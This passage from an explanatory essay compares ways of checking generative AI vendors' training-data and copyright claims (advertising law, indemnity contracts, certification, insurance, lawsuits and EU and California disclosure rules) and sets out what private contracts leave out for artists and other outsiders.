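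The FTC would find it harder to challenge "commercially safe" than "trained solely on licensed content and public-domain content." Courts usually excuse vague praise, and Adobe defines "commercially safe" as a thoughtful approach to development, which is almost impossible to disprove. The second phrase is a factual statement that investigators could compare with Adobe's records. Adobe would say that "licensed" includes open licences and the AI images that contributors licensed to it. The FTC could reply that a reasonable buyer would take the claim to mean that no scraped work was used. There doesn't seem to have been such a case against Adobe.

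The FTC can demand internal documents, which gives it much better evidence than a certifier working from a company's own account. It usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can get an order, and breaking that order can cost the company more than $50,000 per violation. Competitors can sue for false advertising under the federal Lanham Act if the claim lost them business. A rival stock library would have the motive and the knowledge to do that. Artists could use the Lanham Act only if they could show that the advertising itself hurt them commercially, which is harder to prove than the copying.

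### Five kinds of check

The table divides regulation into disclosure rules and advertising law, because they work at different times.

| Check | Harms covered | Whom it protects | How anyone verifies the claim | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indemnity contract | Listed infringement claims, minus exclusions | The paying customer | Nobody has to examine the model | Pays after a claim |
| Fairly Trained certificate | Training without a rights holder's consent | Rights holders, and buyers who care about consent | A nonprofit reviews a written submission every year | Before purchase, if the company applies |
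| Insurance | Losses named in the policy, which increasingly excludes generative AI | The policyholder, and people with claims against it | The insurer can ask for records or an audit | Conditions before a loss, payment afterwards |
| Lawsuit | Infringement, or losses from misleading statements | The people who sue, or the company in a derivative suit | A court can order the developer to hand over data and emails | Usually years after the harm |
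| Disclosure rules (EU and California) | Hidden sources of training data, and in the EU weak copyright policies | Copyright owners and the public | EU officials can investigate but don't check each work; California has no routine check | Around release, with penalties later |
| Advertising law | False claims about the product | Customers and honest competitors | Investigators can demand documents | After the claim is public |

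Court orders give the deepest look at the data. A judge made Midjourney copy its training images for the studios' lawyers, which is far more than a certifier or an EU official normally asks for. But reviewing millions of images takes money, which the studios have, and the evidence often stays confidential.

### What the market does better

Vendors offered indemnities before regulators could enforce comparable rules. Most large vendors were offering one by January 2024. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers had to add the rules for general-purpose models later. Those rules began to apply in August 2025, and the power to fine companies for breaking them came a year later. A retailer that needed reassurance in 2023 could get a contract, but would have had to wait three years for a regulator that could issue those fines.

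A contract can also be tailored to how the customer uses the tool. The retailer could ask a vendor to cover cropped pictures or a reprint of its catalogue, while a bank using a code generator could ask for different protection. A law that has to cover chatbots, music generators and picture tools can't easily be that specific. The parties to a contract also don't have to wait for courts to settle fair use, since they can agree in advance who pays if the developer is wrong about it.

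These advantages go mostly to customers with bargaining power, since small ones have to accept the standard terms or find another product.

### What the market leaves out

The illustrator, the photographer and the fruit seller have no contract with the retailer's AI vendor, so they can't enforce the indemnity, ask for better terms or see what the vendor knows about its data. The vendor and the customer both want cheap legal protection, and they can get it without asking any of these people. For example, Adobe's cover for Google and OpenAI models makes those models easier for a business to buy but does nothing for the artists whose work trained them.

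Contracts can also keep evidence from outsiders, because vendors can settle complaints privately. If a model repeatedly copies one illustrator's work, she may never learn that it did so for other customers.

Outsiders can sue without a contract, and class actions make this affordable for some of them, as they did for the authors who settled with Anthropic. But Kleiner and Tanzer both seek to represent owners of registered copyrights, and a stock photographer with 10,000 pictures has probably not registered most of them. People who object to a deepfake or a biased advertisement need laws other than copyright. Regulation can require safeguards that customers have little reason to pay for. The AI Act, for example, makes developers of the most capable models assess and reduce large-scale risks such as help with cyberattacks.

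The public rules have their own weaknesses, since a vague summary may satisfy them and regulators have to choose which companies to investigate. They still improve the private checks. AI Accountability Lab could grade Firefly's data only because EU law had made Adobe publish a summary, and an insurer or a certifier could start from the same document. While disclosure is voluntary, a developer that names its datasets gives plaintiffs evidence that quieter competitors withhold. Requiring all developers to name their datasets would reduce that disadvantage.
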